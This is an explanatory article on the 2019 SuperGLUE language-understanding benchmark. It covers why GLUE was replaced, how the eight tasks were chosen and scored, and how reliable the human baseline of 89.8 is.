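# SuperGLUE: the 2019 language-understanding benchmark that succeeded GLUE

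## Why was GLUE replaced about a year after its release?

SuperGLUE is a set of eight tasks for comparing computer systems that process written English. A team from New York University, Facebook AI Research, the University of Washington and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, released it in 2019. A system's score is the plain average of its eight task scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and non-expert people score an estimated 89.8. SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine tasks that much the same team had published in April 2018. The team wrote then that existing methods could not solve GLUE, but fourteen months later a Microsoft system scored higher on it than the estimate for people.

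### How GLUE worked

Each GLUE task is a set of short items whose right answers people have already settled. Developers receive a training set with the answers and a test set without them. To get a score, they run their system on the test items and upload its predictions to a website, which marks them and can add the result to a public leaderboard (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*). Keeping the test answers private stops anyone from training a system on them. The upload system also lets the organisers limit how often a team uses the test set, as Samuel Bowman, the New York University linguist who led the work, notes in the slides of *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*. Without a limit, a team could submit many variants and keep whichever happened to score best.

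Bowman's slides also give a practical motive. Machine-learning researchers from outside the language field were increasingly trying new techniques on language tasks, but they did not always pick tasks that specialists still considered unsolved. GLUE gave them a ready-made set of nine. Each task takes one or two sentences as input and requires a category or a number as output, so almost any kind of system can enter. The table lists the tasks with training-set sizes from *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019).

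| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a string of words is a possible English sentence | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
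| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question | 108,000 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a pronoun in a sentence refers to a particular noun | 634 |

GLUE's items are mostly easy for a fluent reader. In the CoLA task, for example, "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is a possible sentence, and "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" is not (Bowman, 2019, *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, slides).

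Wang and colleagues deliberately made the training sets uneven in size to reward systems that carry knowledge from one task to another. A system that starts from nothing can learn little from a task with 634 examples. The overall GLUE score is an average that weights every task equally, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000, and this weighting determined when machines overtook people on the benchmark.

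### From 63.7 to 83.8

Nearly all of the progress on GLUE came from pretraining, which is training a neural network on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it for any particular task. Developers usually train the network to predict a missing word or the next word. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of one task.

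Until 2018 pretraining mostly stopped at single words. Developers started from word embeddings, lists of numbers that encode which words keep company with which. The linguist Tal Linzen, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, said that a network with only this preparation would treat "a man bit the dog" and "a dog bit the man" as the same thing. The best GLUE baseline of this kind, with no sharing of training between tasks, scored 63.7 according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*. (The table in the GLUE paper has 63.9.)

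ELMo uses two pretrained language models, one running forwards through a sentence and one backwards, to represent each word according to the words around it. A separate network for each task then uses those representations. With ELMo, the GLUE team's system scored 66.5 when trained on one task at a time and 70.0 when trained on all the tasks together. Accounts of GLUE's early days quote both figures as the starting point.

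OpenAI's GPT followed in June 2018 with a score of 72.8. Its developers pretrained it on long passages from some 11,000 books and then fine-tuned the whole network for each task, whereas ELMo had supplied input to another model. In October Google released BERT, which had roughly 300 million adjustable parameters to GPT's 100 million. In pretraining, BERT also had to predict words hidden in the middle of a text from the context on both sides. Adapting it to a new task took one additional output layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports a GLUE score of 80.5, 7.7 points above GPT; the SuperGLUE paper gives 80.2. On CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, scores rose from 15.7 for the plain word-embedding baseline to 35.0 for the ELMo system, 45.4 for GPT and 60.5 for BERT. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the general reaction in the field was "incredulity", since BERT was coming close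 to what researchers had thought was the limit on many of the tasks.

After BERT, the gains were smaller and came from refinements. For MT-DNN, Microsoft trained BERT on all nine GLUE tasks at once and then fine-tuned it for each, which raised the score to 82.2. Liu and colleagues then added distillation. For each of four tasks, they trained three copies of the network, averaged the probabilities the copies assigned to each possible answer, and trained a new network on both those averages and the correct answers. The averages carry more information than the correct answers alone because they also show how close the choice between answers was. The gain was largest where data were scarce, with the RTE score rising from 75.5 to 85.1. The overall score on 1 April 2019 was 83.7, and the next two systems scored 83.3 and 83.2. A month later, the first SuperGLUE preprint gave the best score as 83.8.

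### The human estimate of 87.1

GLUE had no human score when it was released. Bowman and Nikita Nangia added one in February 2019 and described their method that May in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). They hired online crowdworkers, who read brief instructions for each task and practised on 20 examples with the answers available. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 items at random from each test set (145 for WNLI, whose test set is small) and collected five workers' answers to each item. They used the majority answer as the human one, except on STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. These answers received a GLUE score of 87.1, calculated in the same way as for any other entry.

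On 24 May, the best system was MT-DNN, which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, with an average score of 83.9. Crowdworkers led it by 3.2 points and were ahead on six of the nine tasks, but WNLI alone accounted for the whole lead. They scored 95.9 on WNLI, while MT-DNN scored 65.1, which is what a system gets by always giving the more frequent answer. Because the nine tasks are weighted equally, that 30.8-point difference added 3.4 points to the crowdworkers' average lead. Over the other eight tasks taken together, MT-DNN was already level with them.

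Nangia and Bowman stress that 87.1 is a low estimate of human performance, so it is unclear how much the result shows about language ability. On CoLA their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On QQP the machines led by more than 12 points on one of the two metrics, but Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing short instructions that matched the labels in the data. A system fine-tuned on 364,000 labelled pairs can learn the labellers' habits, which a person cannot do from 20 examples. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 in the full comparison. Selecting items by human agreement favours the humans, so the wider gap is not a fairer measure, but it suggests that unclear instructions had lowered their scores.

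Nangia and Bowman also tested BERT with fewer labelled training examples. With at most 5,000 per task, its score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, and with 500 it fell to 68.5. Near-human scores on GLUE therefore depended heavily on large labelled training sets. They concluded that later benchmarks should perhaps focus on learning from small training sets, and added that they had already helped to prepare such a benchmark, SuperGLUE.

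### A successor under way before the human score fell

The team began building SuperGLUE before machines had beaten people on GLUE. They first put out an open call for task proposals to the language-processing community, which brought in 30 to 40 candidates by Bowman's count. When Wang and colleagues posted the first version of the SuperGLUE preprint on 2 May 2019, the best GLUE system was still 3.3 points below people. They planned a trial release for early May and meant to freeze the benchmark in early July.

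A new version of Microsoft's MT-DNN passed GLUE's human score of 87.1 on 6 June, five weeks after that preprint. Microsoft (2019) announced a score of 87.6 and attributed the advance mainly to WNLI, a small task with 146 test items. The items are built so that word statistics don't help. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the pronoun "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Microsoft's researchers handled WNLI separately, using a model that computes how similar in meaning the pronoun is to each noun it might refer to, and their score on the task rose from 65.1 to 89.0. That gain added 2.7 points to the GLUE average, which would otherwise have been about 84.9, well below the human score.

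Other models soon beat the human estimate by a wider margin. By early July XLNet, a newer pretrained model, had scored 88.4 overall and beaten the human estimate on four of the nine tasks. When Wang and colleagues revised their preprint on 12 July, the top score had gone from 3.3 points below the human estimate to 1.3 points above it. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington had trained for longer and on over ten times as much data, then took first place with 88.5.

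The team replaced GLUE because it had lost its headroom, the gap between the best system's score and the human score. This was clear by the spring. When the leading entries on a benchmark differ by tenths of a point, researchers learn little about which methods are better. Scores can still rise past the human estimate, as they did on GLUE, but it becomes hard to know whether a further point reflects better handling of English or a closer fit to the way a particular dataset was labelled.

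Wang and colleagues did not take the scores to mean that machines understood English as well as people do. GLUE includes a diagnostic set of hand-built sentence pairs, not counted in the average, that tests particular features of language such as double negation and the scope of quantifiers. On this set, the systems of mid-2019 scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a correlation measure where 1 is a perfect match with the right answers and 0 is chance. On some features, the systems scored at or below chance. The team therefore concluded in the July preprint that much remained to be done towards GLUE's original goals, but that GLUE's average could no longer measure progress towards them.

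All six GLUE authors also worked on SuperGLUE: Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh, Julian Michael, Felix Hill, Omer Levy and Bowman. Nangia and Yada Pruksachatkun, both at New York University, joined them. By then, Singh had moved from New York University to Facebook AI Research, and Levy had moved there from the University of Washington.

SuperGLUE's task list was still changing while systems were passing the human score on GLUE. The 2 May version of the SuperGLUE paper gives the number of tasks as seven in the text but lists only six in the table. The 12 July version has eight in both places. Its table adds BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and ReCoRD, in which a system fills in a missing name in a statement about a news article.

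SuperGLUE launched publicly on 14 August 2019, the date on Facebook AI's *New advances in natural language processing to better connect people* (2019). A VentureBeat report from launch day is consistent with that date. The announcement introduced the benchmark, its leaderboard and a software toolkit, and named New York University as the leading partner. By then, RoBERTa's developers had already tried their model on the new tasks, and it had passed the human baseline on one of them, the reading-comprehension task MultiRC. The SuperGLUE paper appeared that December as a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

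## What does SuperGLUE test, and how were its tasks chosen?

All eight SuperGLUE tasks use datasets that researchers had already built for other purposes. The SuperGLUE team's work was mostly choosing among such datasets, relying heavily on how well one model, BERT, did on them.

### Six criteria and a filter

Wang and colleagues set six conditions for a task:

- **Substance:** it had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
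- **Difficulty:** it had to be beyond the best systems of the day but within reach of most college-educated English speakers. This ruled out specialist material such as medical notes.
- **Marking:** a computer had to be able to score the answers in a way that agrees with human judgement. Some tasks in which a system writes its own text failed here, because the automatic measures for them were poor.
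- **Public data:** training data had to exist already, preferably with test answers that the team could keep private.
- **Format:** inputs and outputs had to be fairly simple, so that entrants would not spend their effort on designing a special network for each task.
- **Licence:** researchers had to be free to use and redistribute the data.

The team immediately rejected some of the 30 or so proposals from the open call because of their licensing or format. Many medical datasets, for example, are available only to people credentialed by their owners. For each remaining candidate, the team fine-tuned BERT and obtained a human score. It dropped tasks that people needed long training to do and tasks on which BERT scored too close to humans.

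Wang and colleagues dropped PAWS-Wiki for the second reason. It asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, and BERT got 91.9% right against 84% for crowdworkers. On GAP, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, crowdworkers led BERT by 94.9 to 91.0, but the team considered the margin too small. They also dropped Query Well-Formedness, which asks whether a search query is a proper question, although the human lead there was 6.1 points. They give no cut-off, but the narrowest gap between people and plain BERT among the eight tasks they kept is 10.5 points.

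A low human score did not always mean that a task was hard. The team called its human baselines conservative and noted that they depended on clear instructions and attentive workers. One rejected dataset, Empathetic Reactions, asks how distressed a reader felt after a news story. The workers' answers correlated with the recorded ratings at 0.35, and BERT's at 0.55. BERT had learned the labelling habits from the training data, an advantage that systems also had on GLUE.

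### The eight tasks

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a short passage is yes or no | 9,427 | Accuracy |
| CB | Whether a text entails a clause embedded in it, contradicts it or leaves it open | 250 | Accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third | 400 | Accuracy |
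| MultiRC | Which candidate answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 5,100 answers to 456 questions | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills a gap in a statement about it | 101,000 | F1 and exact match |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 6,000 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun | 554 | Accuracy |

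In one COPA item, a system must choose the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" from two options, "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". The first is correct because a shadow needs a light source. A system that only matched words would pick the second, because it repeats "grass". The BERT baseline scores the sentence with each option separately and picks the option with the higher score. It is right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

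WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two contexts. One item pairs "Room and board" with "He nailed boards across the windows". "Board" means meals in the first and planks in the second, so the right answer is that the senses differ. The team's baseline built on plain word embeddings, which cannot tell two senses of a word apart, scored 53.0, close to guessing. BERT scored 69.5.

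RTE and WSC come from GLUE, and Wang and colleagues describe them as its two hardest tasks. SuperGLUE keeps RTE's data and format unchanged. Systems' scores on RTE rose from about 56% when GLUE launched to 86.3% by July 2019, about seven points below the human score.

WSC replaces WNLI, GLUE's small pronoun task. Sentences from WNLI's training set often reappeared with the opposite label in its development set, the labelled examples that developers use to check a system. A system that memorised the training data could therefore score far below chance. WSC's training, development and test sets share no sentences. According to the May preprint, WSC's development items are classic Winograd sentences, like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators, while its test items come from fiction. The test items offer more nouns to choose from but contain little or no ambiguity, so the scored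 part of the task is a weaker test of the commonsense reasoning for which Winograd sentences are known.

SuperGLUE also has a wider range of task formats than GLUE. The SuperGLUE team explained in its reply to reviewers, which NeurIPS published, that BERT generally did well on existing sentence-pair tasks, probably because its pretraining already used pairs of text segments. Question answering over whole paragraphs was less similar to that pretraining.

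### Scoring, diagnostics and rules

When a task has two metrics, Wang and colleagues average them to get the task's score. They weight all tasks equally in the overall SuperGLUE score because they had no fair way to favour some over others. In the May preprint, they added that giving more weight to tasks with plentiful data would draw research towards problems that existing methods already handled fairly well.

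The second metric often shows that the first overstates a system's performance. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. For CB, the team calculates F1 separately for each of the three possible answers and averages the results, because one answer is rare. A system that always gives the most common answer gets 48.4% of CB items right but has an F1 of only 21.7, because its F1 is zero for the other two answers. On MultiRC, BERT has an F1 of 70.0 over individual candidate answers but scores 24.0 on exact match, which gives credit only when the system judges every candidate answer to a question correctly.

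SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the score. The first is GLUE's collection of hand-built sentence pairs, now with two possible labels instead of three. Entrants label the pairs with the model they used for RTE. On a two-label version of GLUE's correlation measure, multiplied by 100, people score 77, BERT 23 and BERT++ 38. BERT++ is the team's strongest baseline, a BERT with extra training on related datasets for some tasks.

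The second set, Winogender, checks for gender bias. Its items come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the gender parity score is the percentage of pairs on which the system gives the same answer. BERT++ scores 99.4 on parity, slightly above the 99.3 for people. But a system can get perfect parity by giving every item the same answer, and BERT++'s accuracy is 51.4%, close to guessing, compared with 99.7% for people.

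Wang and colleagues say that a poor result on Winogender is clear evidence of bias, but a good one does not show that a model is free of it. The set covers only one kind of social bias and has no items with gender-neutral "they". Winogender became more informative once systems could do the underlying task. Bowman (2020) reported in *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* that T5, a later Google model, was ten times as likely as people to act on irrelevant gender information.

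Entrants upload their predictions as on GLUE, at most twice a day and six times a month. Results stay private unless the entrant asks to appear on the public leaderboard and supplies a description or a link to a paper. Anonymous entries need a full paper. Entrants may train on any other data, public or private, but for the eight tasks they must use SuperGLUE's versions of the datasets. They may not use the unlabelled test items during development or let a system share information between test items. They also may not use the dictionary data from which the WiC labels came, since it would reveal the answers.

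The rules allow any type of method, and entrants can use different models for the eight tasks. The team's own BERT baseline uses a separately fine-tuned copy of BERT for each task.

### The starting gap

The table gives the baselines in the NeurIPS version of the paper, with the two metrics averaged where a task has two.

| Task | Always the commonest answer | BERT | BERT++ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
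| BoolQ | 62.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | 35.1 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **47.1** | **69.0** | **71.5** | **89.8** |

BERT++ is BERT with extra training for four tasks. The team trained it on MultiNLI, the large collection of entailment examples used in GLUE's MNLI task, before fine-tuning it for BoolQ, CB and RTE. For COPA, they first trained it on SWAG, a dataset about choosing the most likely continuation of a described situation. The extra training helped most on CB and RTE, where scores each rose by more than seven points.

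Humans scored 18.3 points higher than BERT++, and about a quarter of that gap came from WSC, which has 146 test items. On WSC, BERT scored slightly lower than a system that always gives the most common answer. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the small training set and to not having generated extra training examples. Other groups had generated extra examples for WNLI, a different version of the task, and reached 90.4% by July 2019. That figure does not apply directly to WSC, but it suggests that the published gap overstated how far the best methods known at the time were behind humans.

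### Choosing tasks by one model's weakness

The gap also reflects how the team chose the tasks. They dropped candidates on which BERT did well or people did badly, and both kinds of removal widened the gap. An average over all the proposals the team tested would have shown BERT closer to people. The 18.3-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how far BERT trailed people in reading English generally.

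In the May preprint, Wang and colleagues compared BERT++ with people on six tasks and found a gap of about 20 points. They wrote that the gap was not "massive", although they had aimed for difficulty and kept only the hardest submissions. Their explanation was that models like BERT are "genuinely fairly effective at sentence understanding in non-adversarial settings", meaning on text not designed to trip them up. The NeurIPS version omits this remark from its discussion of results.

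Bowman and Dahl (2021) write in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the SuperGLUE team had to exclude the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. But the appendix to the 2019 paper also lists tasks rejected over format or access, and others, such as GAP, on which people still did better than models. Either way, the team had few hard tasks to choose from, not many more than the eight it selected.

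Choosing tasks on which BERT did poorly also affected what SuperGLUE measures. People still clearly outperformed models on the GLUE tasks with the least training data, so the team deliberately included more small datasets. Three of the eight tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples, and only ReCoRD has more than about 10,000. A high score therefore depends on how well a system applies what it learned elsewhere, as well as on how well it handles English. The team wanted this because it expected progress to come from better transfer between tasks. But a weak score on COPA, which has 400 training examples, may reflect too little training on the task more than poor causal reasoning.

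Bowman and Dahl object to building test sets from examples that a current model gets wrong, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Because such a test set leaves out the items the old model got right, a new model can score higher just by making different mistakes. The objection applies only weakly to SuperGLUE, whose makers selected whole datasets and kept the items that BERT could already answer. A milder form of the problem remains, because a task can be hard for BERT due to its format or small training set, and a later model can overcome either obstacle without reading much better.

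### The claim to be "general-purpose"

Wang and colleagues present SuperGLUE as a measure of "progress toward general-purpose language understanding technologies" for English. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a collection of datasets cannot measure such progress. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for categories such as carrots and things found on walls, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

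Raji and colleagues mainly argue that a benchmark meant to represent a general ability should derive its tasks from an account of what that ability consists of. The tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE instead came from what researchers happened to propose, filtered for licences, formats and headroom. Raji and colleagues credit this procedure to the GLUE paper, but it is SuperGLUE's. They call such collections "samples of convenience" and argue that the tasks do not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, citing negation and pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words). They grant that a good average shows that a system can perform across the included tasks.

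They also object that the benchmarks don't separate knowledge of English from knowledge of the world. A system can apply its knowledge of English grammar to any text, whereas facts about the world have no natural limit. SuperGLUE's own examples support this objection, since some require outside knowledge and others require ignoring it. The COPA item about the shadow requires a fact about light that the text leaves out. In an RTE item, the text mentions the death of the actor Christopher Reeve's widow, and a system must decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. He did, but the correct answer is no because the text does not say so.

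In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer asked whether the tasks had been chosen for any deeper reason than being "more difficult". The SuperGLUE team conceded that it had not started from a list of skills. It explained that the field had no standard list, and that most tasks require several skills at once, so a score could not show which of them a system had learned. The team had instead looked for difficulty and variety among existing tasks that researchers already took seriously. It added that several tasks do have a clear target, such as causal reasoning in COPA, and that the diagnostic set covers specific features of language. It also considered some overlap between tasks useful, because it showed whether a system could still apply an ability when the wording and format changed.

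The two sides agree on how the tasks were picked but disagree about what a score on them supports. The team's answer explains why it could not do better in 2019, but the eight available datasets are still not a representative sample of English. Bowman and Dahl later accepted that there is "no general way to prove" that a benchmark faithfully measures the ability it is meant to test. But the 2019 claim was narrower than the one Raji and colleagues attack most forcefully. It concerned progress towards a goal, in one language, and the team pointed to the diagnostic results as evidence of what systems still could not do.

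The leaderboard rules fit the word "general-purpose" less well. In his 2020 talk, Bowman described the goal as a model that already understands English when it starts on a new task. Entrants to SuperGLUE may submit eight separate models, each fine-tuned on labelled examples of its one task, and they see all the tasks in advance. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method can be adapted to eight known problems, which is useful to know about a pretrained model but falls short of that goal.

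Later evidence suggests that the choice of tasks affects even how models rank against each other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the SuperGLUE task scores of about 55 models and ranked the models on every possible subset of the tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks out of eight produced six different winners. The order of the top three or top five varied far more, with almost 60 different rankings across the 70 sets. If the tasks were interchangeable measures of one general ability, any four should usually have been enough to identify the best model. But many of the models were variants of the same basic design, and small differences in score can easily change the order of such similar models. The result is a reason for caution about narrow leads on the leaderboard, and it has less bearing on gaps as wide as the one between BERT and people.

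## How was the human score of 89.8 measured, and how reliable is it?

The human score of 89.8 is the average of eight estimates, one per task. The SuperGLUE team collected four of them by hiring online workers to answer items from BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC. It took the other four from earlier papers, which had measured human performance in different ways. The average is uncertain by about a point in either direction from sampling error alone, and it also contains other errors that are harder to estimate.

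### The new crowdwork

Wang and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and modelled their procedure on the one used for GLUE's human score. In a practice round, each worker first read short instructions, then answered up to 30 examples from the task's development set, comparing each answer with the correct one. To reach the scored round, a worker had to complete at least five practice examples and do at least as well as the median worker.

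For the scored round, the team drew 100 random items from each test set except WSC, where workers answered all 146. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. Pay averaged an estimated $23.75 an hour in both rounds. The GLUE workers had earned about $17 an hour for scored work and $7.60 for practice.

The median rule may have filtered out fewer careless workers than it seems to. The practice instructions told workers to answer, reveal the correct label and then submit, so workers could have corrected wrong answers before submitting. Nangia and Bowman had the same problem on GLUE and said they could not use practice results as a substantial filter.

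CB needed an extra step because workers rated how certain a speaker was that a statement was true on a seven-point scale, and the team then had to group the ratings into the task's three answers. SuperGLUE includes only CB items on which the original annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. The team used the excluded, more ambiguous items for practice, so the workers trained on harder items than they were scored on. The workers' reported accuracy was 98.9%, which is impossible on exactly 100 items marked right or wrong, so the scored sample was probably slightly smaller.

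### The four borrowed estimates

The human RTE score of 93.6 comes from Nangia and Bowman, whose workers answered 500 of the task's test items for GLUE. The SuperGLUE paper gives the size of the RTE test set as 300, which can't be right if workers answered 500 items. The software library GluonNLP loads 3,000 items from the SuperGLUE data, so the paper's figure is almost certainly missing a zero.

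For WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) asked four people to label 100 test items each. The annotators scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, which average to the human score of 80.0. They were not lexicographers, and they did not know how many senses a dictionary gave for each word or how it distinguished them. According to Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, sense definitions would have raised the scores substantially.

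The human score on ReCoRD comes from questions that people had already answered correctly. For *ReCoRD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) generated 770,000 questions automatically by removing names from sentences in news articles. They discarded the 68% that an existing reading-comprehension system could answer and gave the rest to crowdworkers, who got about half of them right. A question entered the test set only if two workers in succession answered it correctly. Zhang and colleagues then collected one more answer to each of the 10,000 test questions, and these answers scored 91.7 on F1 and 91.3 on exact match.

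The MultiRC estimate is the hardest to trace. For *Looking Beyond the Surface* (2018), Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues had four native English speakers judge the candidate answers and averaged their decisions, which gave an F1 of 81.8. They reported no exact-match score, so the 51.9 in the SuperGLUE paper presumably comes from a later calculation.

Those four people answered only part of SuperGLUE's MultiRC test set, as Wang and colleagues note. The dataset's website, CogComp's *MultiRC*, lists a first batch of test data released in spring 2018 and a second in spring 2019, and SuperGLUE scores systems on both together. Khashabi and colleagues published in June 2018, so the four people very probably answered the first batch.

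The SuperGLUE paper also seems to mislabel the size of the MultiRC test set, which it gives as 1,800 answers to 166 questions. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 9,693 candidate answers. At about 5.4 candidates per question, that is roughly 1,800 questions, so 166 is probably the number of paragraphs. The paper's training figures, 5,100 answers to 456 questions, would likewise mean 5,100 questions about 456 paragraphs.

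| Task | Human score | Test items people answered | Full test set | What counted as the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 | 3,245 | Majority of five |
| CB | 97.35 | About 100 | 250 | Majority of five |
| COPA | 100 | 100 | 500 | Majority of five |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | Probably the first batch | About 1,800 questions | Average of four people's decisions |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | One person's answer |
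| RTE | 93.6 | 500 | 3,000 | Majority of five |
| WiC | 80.0 | About 350 | 1,400 | Each person scored separately, then averaged |
| WSC | 100 | 146 | 146 | Majority of five |

### From task scores to 89.8

The overall score is the plain average of the second column:

(89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100) ÷ 8 = 718.3 ÷ 8 = 89.8

MultiRC lowers the human score more than any other task. Its task score of 66.85 is the average of 81.8 for F1 and 51.9 for exact match. Exact match counts a question as correct only if every candidate answer is judged correctly, so a reader who is right about 89% of individual candidates, with mistakes spread evenly, gets a whole question right only about half the time. If MultiRC were scored on F1 alone, the overall human score would be 91.7.

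Systems face the same exact-match rule, so the low figure is not unfair in itself, but it lets a perfect system beat people by 33 points on MultiRC, which would add 4.1 points to the overall average. A perfect score on WiC would beat people by 20 points and add another 2.5 to the average. A system can therefore do worse than people on COPA and WSC, where people scored 100, and still finish above 89.8.

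### Sampling error

A score from 100 items would differ somewhat on another 100. For a task marked right or wrong, the usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For BoolQ, that is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3.1 percentage points. Because BoolQ is one of eight tasks, it contributes about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the overall score.

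The same formula gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for WiC and 1.1 for RTE. Together with BoolQ, these give the average a standard error of about 0.5, so its 95% range is 89.8 plus or minus roughly one point. The first systems to pass the human score did so by less than this margin. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because this calculation leaves out COPA as well as CB and MultiRC, whose F1 scores need a different formula. A perfect score on 100 COPA items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% on the full test set.

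The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. Different workers or clearer instructions could also have changed the result, and the published scores aren't enough to estimate by how much.

### The 2023 critique

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that human baselines such as SuperGLUE's are too unreliable to support claims that machines outperform people. The most glaring problem, they say, is that people and systems were scored on different sets of items. On BoolQ, for example, people answered 3% of the test set, while systems answered all of it.

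Testing people on a random sample favours neither people nor models, and its only effect is the sampling error already calculated. MultiRC is a more serious case because people answered only the first batch of its test data, which was not a random draw from the two batches combined. Tedeschi and colleagues miss this and list MultiRC among the tasks on which people answered the full test set.

They also object that WiC averages individual scores, while most other tasks use a majority vote, which cancels out one person's mistakes. If five people were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. But the WiC annotators' mistakes were related. Two of them labelled the same 50 items and agreed on 80%, whereas with unrelated mistakes they would have agreed on about 68%. A vote would therefore have added fewer than 14 points to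 the WiC score and fewer than 1.8 to the overall score.

The third complaint is that ReCoRD's workers earned an average of only $3.60 an hour, which Tedeschi and colleagues suggest may partly explain why systems beat them by a wide margin. The error analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests a different cause. People missed about 8% of the questions, and in most of the cases examined they had narrowed down the possible names but could not settle on one. Often two names fitted equally well unless the reader had specific background knowledge, so better pay would not have helped much with those questions.

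### Wrong and debatable labels

Errors in the answer key are a stronger objection. In one MultiRC item, a news story reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81, and the question asks how old he was. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true but "81" and "80" as false. A reader who understands the story can't match all four labels, and so gets no exact-match credit for the question. Tedeschi and colleagues found a similar mistake in BoolQ, where a passage recommends shower gel as a substitute for shampoo but the key marks it as bad for washing hair.

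Random mistakes in the answer key would lower human and system scores equally. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that systems suffer less because they can learn the key's quirks from the training data, as they could on GLUE. This is plausible, but they give examples of errors without estimating how many there are, so they can't show how much the errors lowered the human score.

Some of the disputed labels are also defensible. Tedeschi and colleagues object to CB items in which a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it" and the answer key marks "they should abolish it" as false, because doubting something does not make it untrue. But CB tests what the speaker believes, and the workers were asked to judge that. People matched the key on nearly every CB item.

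WiC has a deeper problem, because its labels record how dictionaries divide up a word's meanings. Its makers took example sentences mainly from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and labelled a pair as matching if both examples were listed under the same sense. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports that looking up the example sentences in WordNet, and guessing when the lookup fails, gets 76.1% of the test items right, though SuperGLUE's rules forbid systems to do this. Because the labels follow WordNet so closely, the human score of 80.0 partly measures how often ordinary readers divide up meanings the way lexicographers do.

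Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a Danish language-technology conference in 2022. The majority disagreed with the official label on three. One pair was "The author gives a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "He had no clear picture of himself or his world". Eighteen of the 25 thought "picture" meant the same in both sentences, but the official label is that the meanings differ. Across all six items, 52% of answers matched the labels, about what guessing would give. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are in a test set of 1,400, and most items are probably clearer than these, since the original annotators scored 80%.

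### Is 89.8 too low?

Wang and colleagues called their human baselines conservative when discussing tasks they had rejected. The description should also apply to the tasks they kept, because they used the same kind of procedure for those. RTE gives some idea of how unclear items affect the score. Nangia and Bowman found a human score of 97.4 on the questions where all five workers agreed, compared with 93.6 overall, although choosing questions by human agreement favours people.

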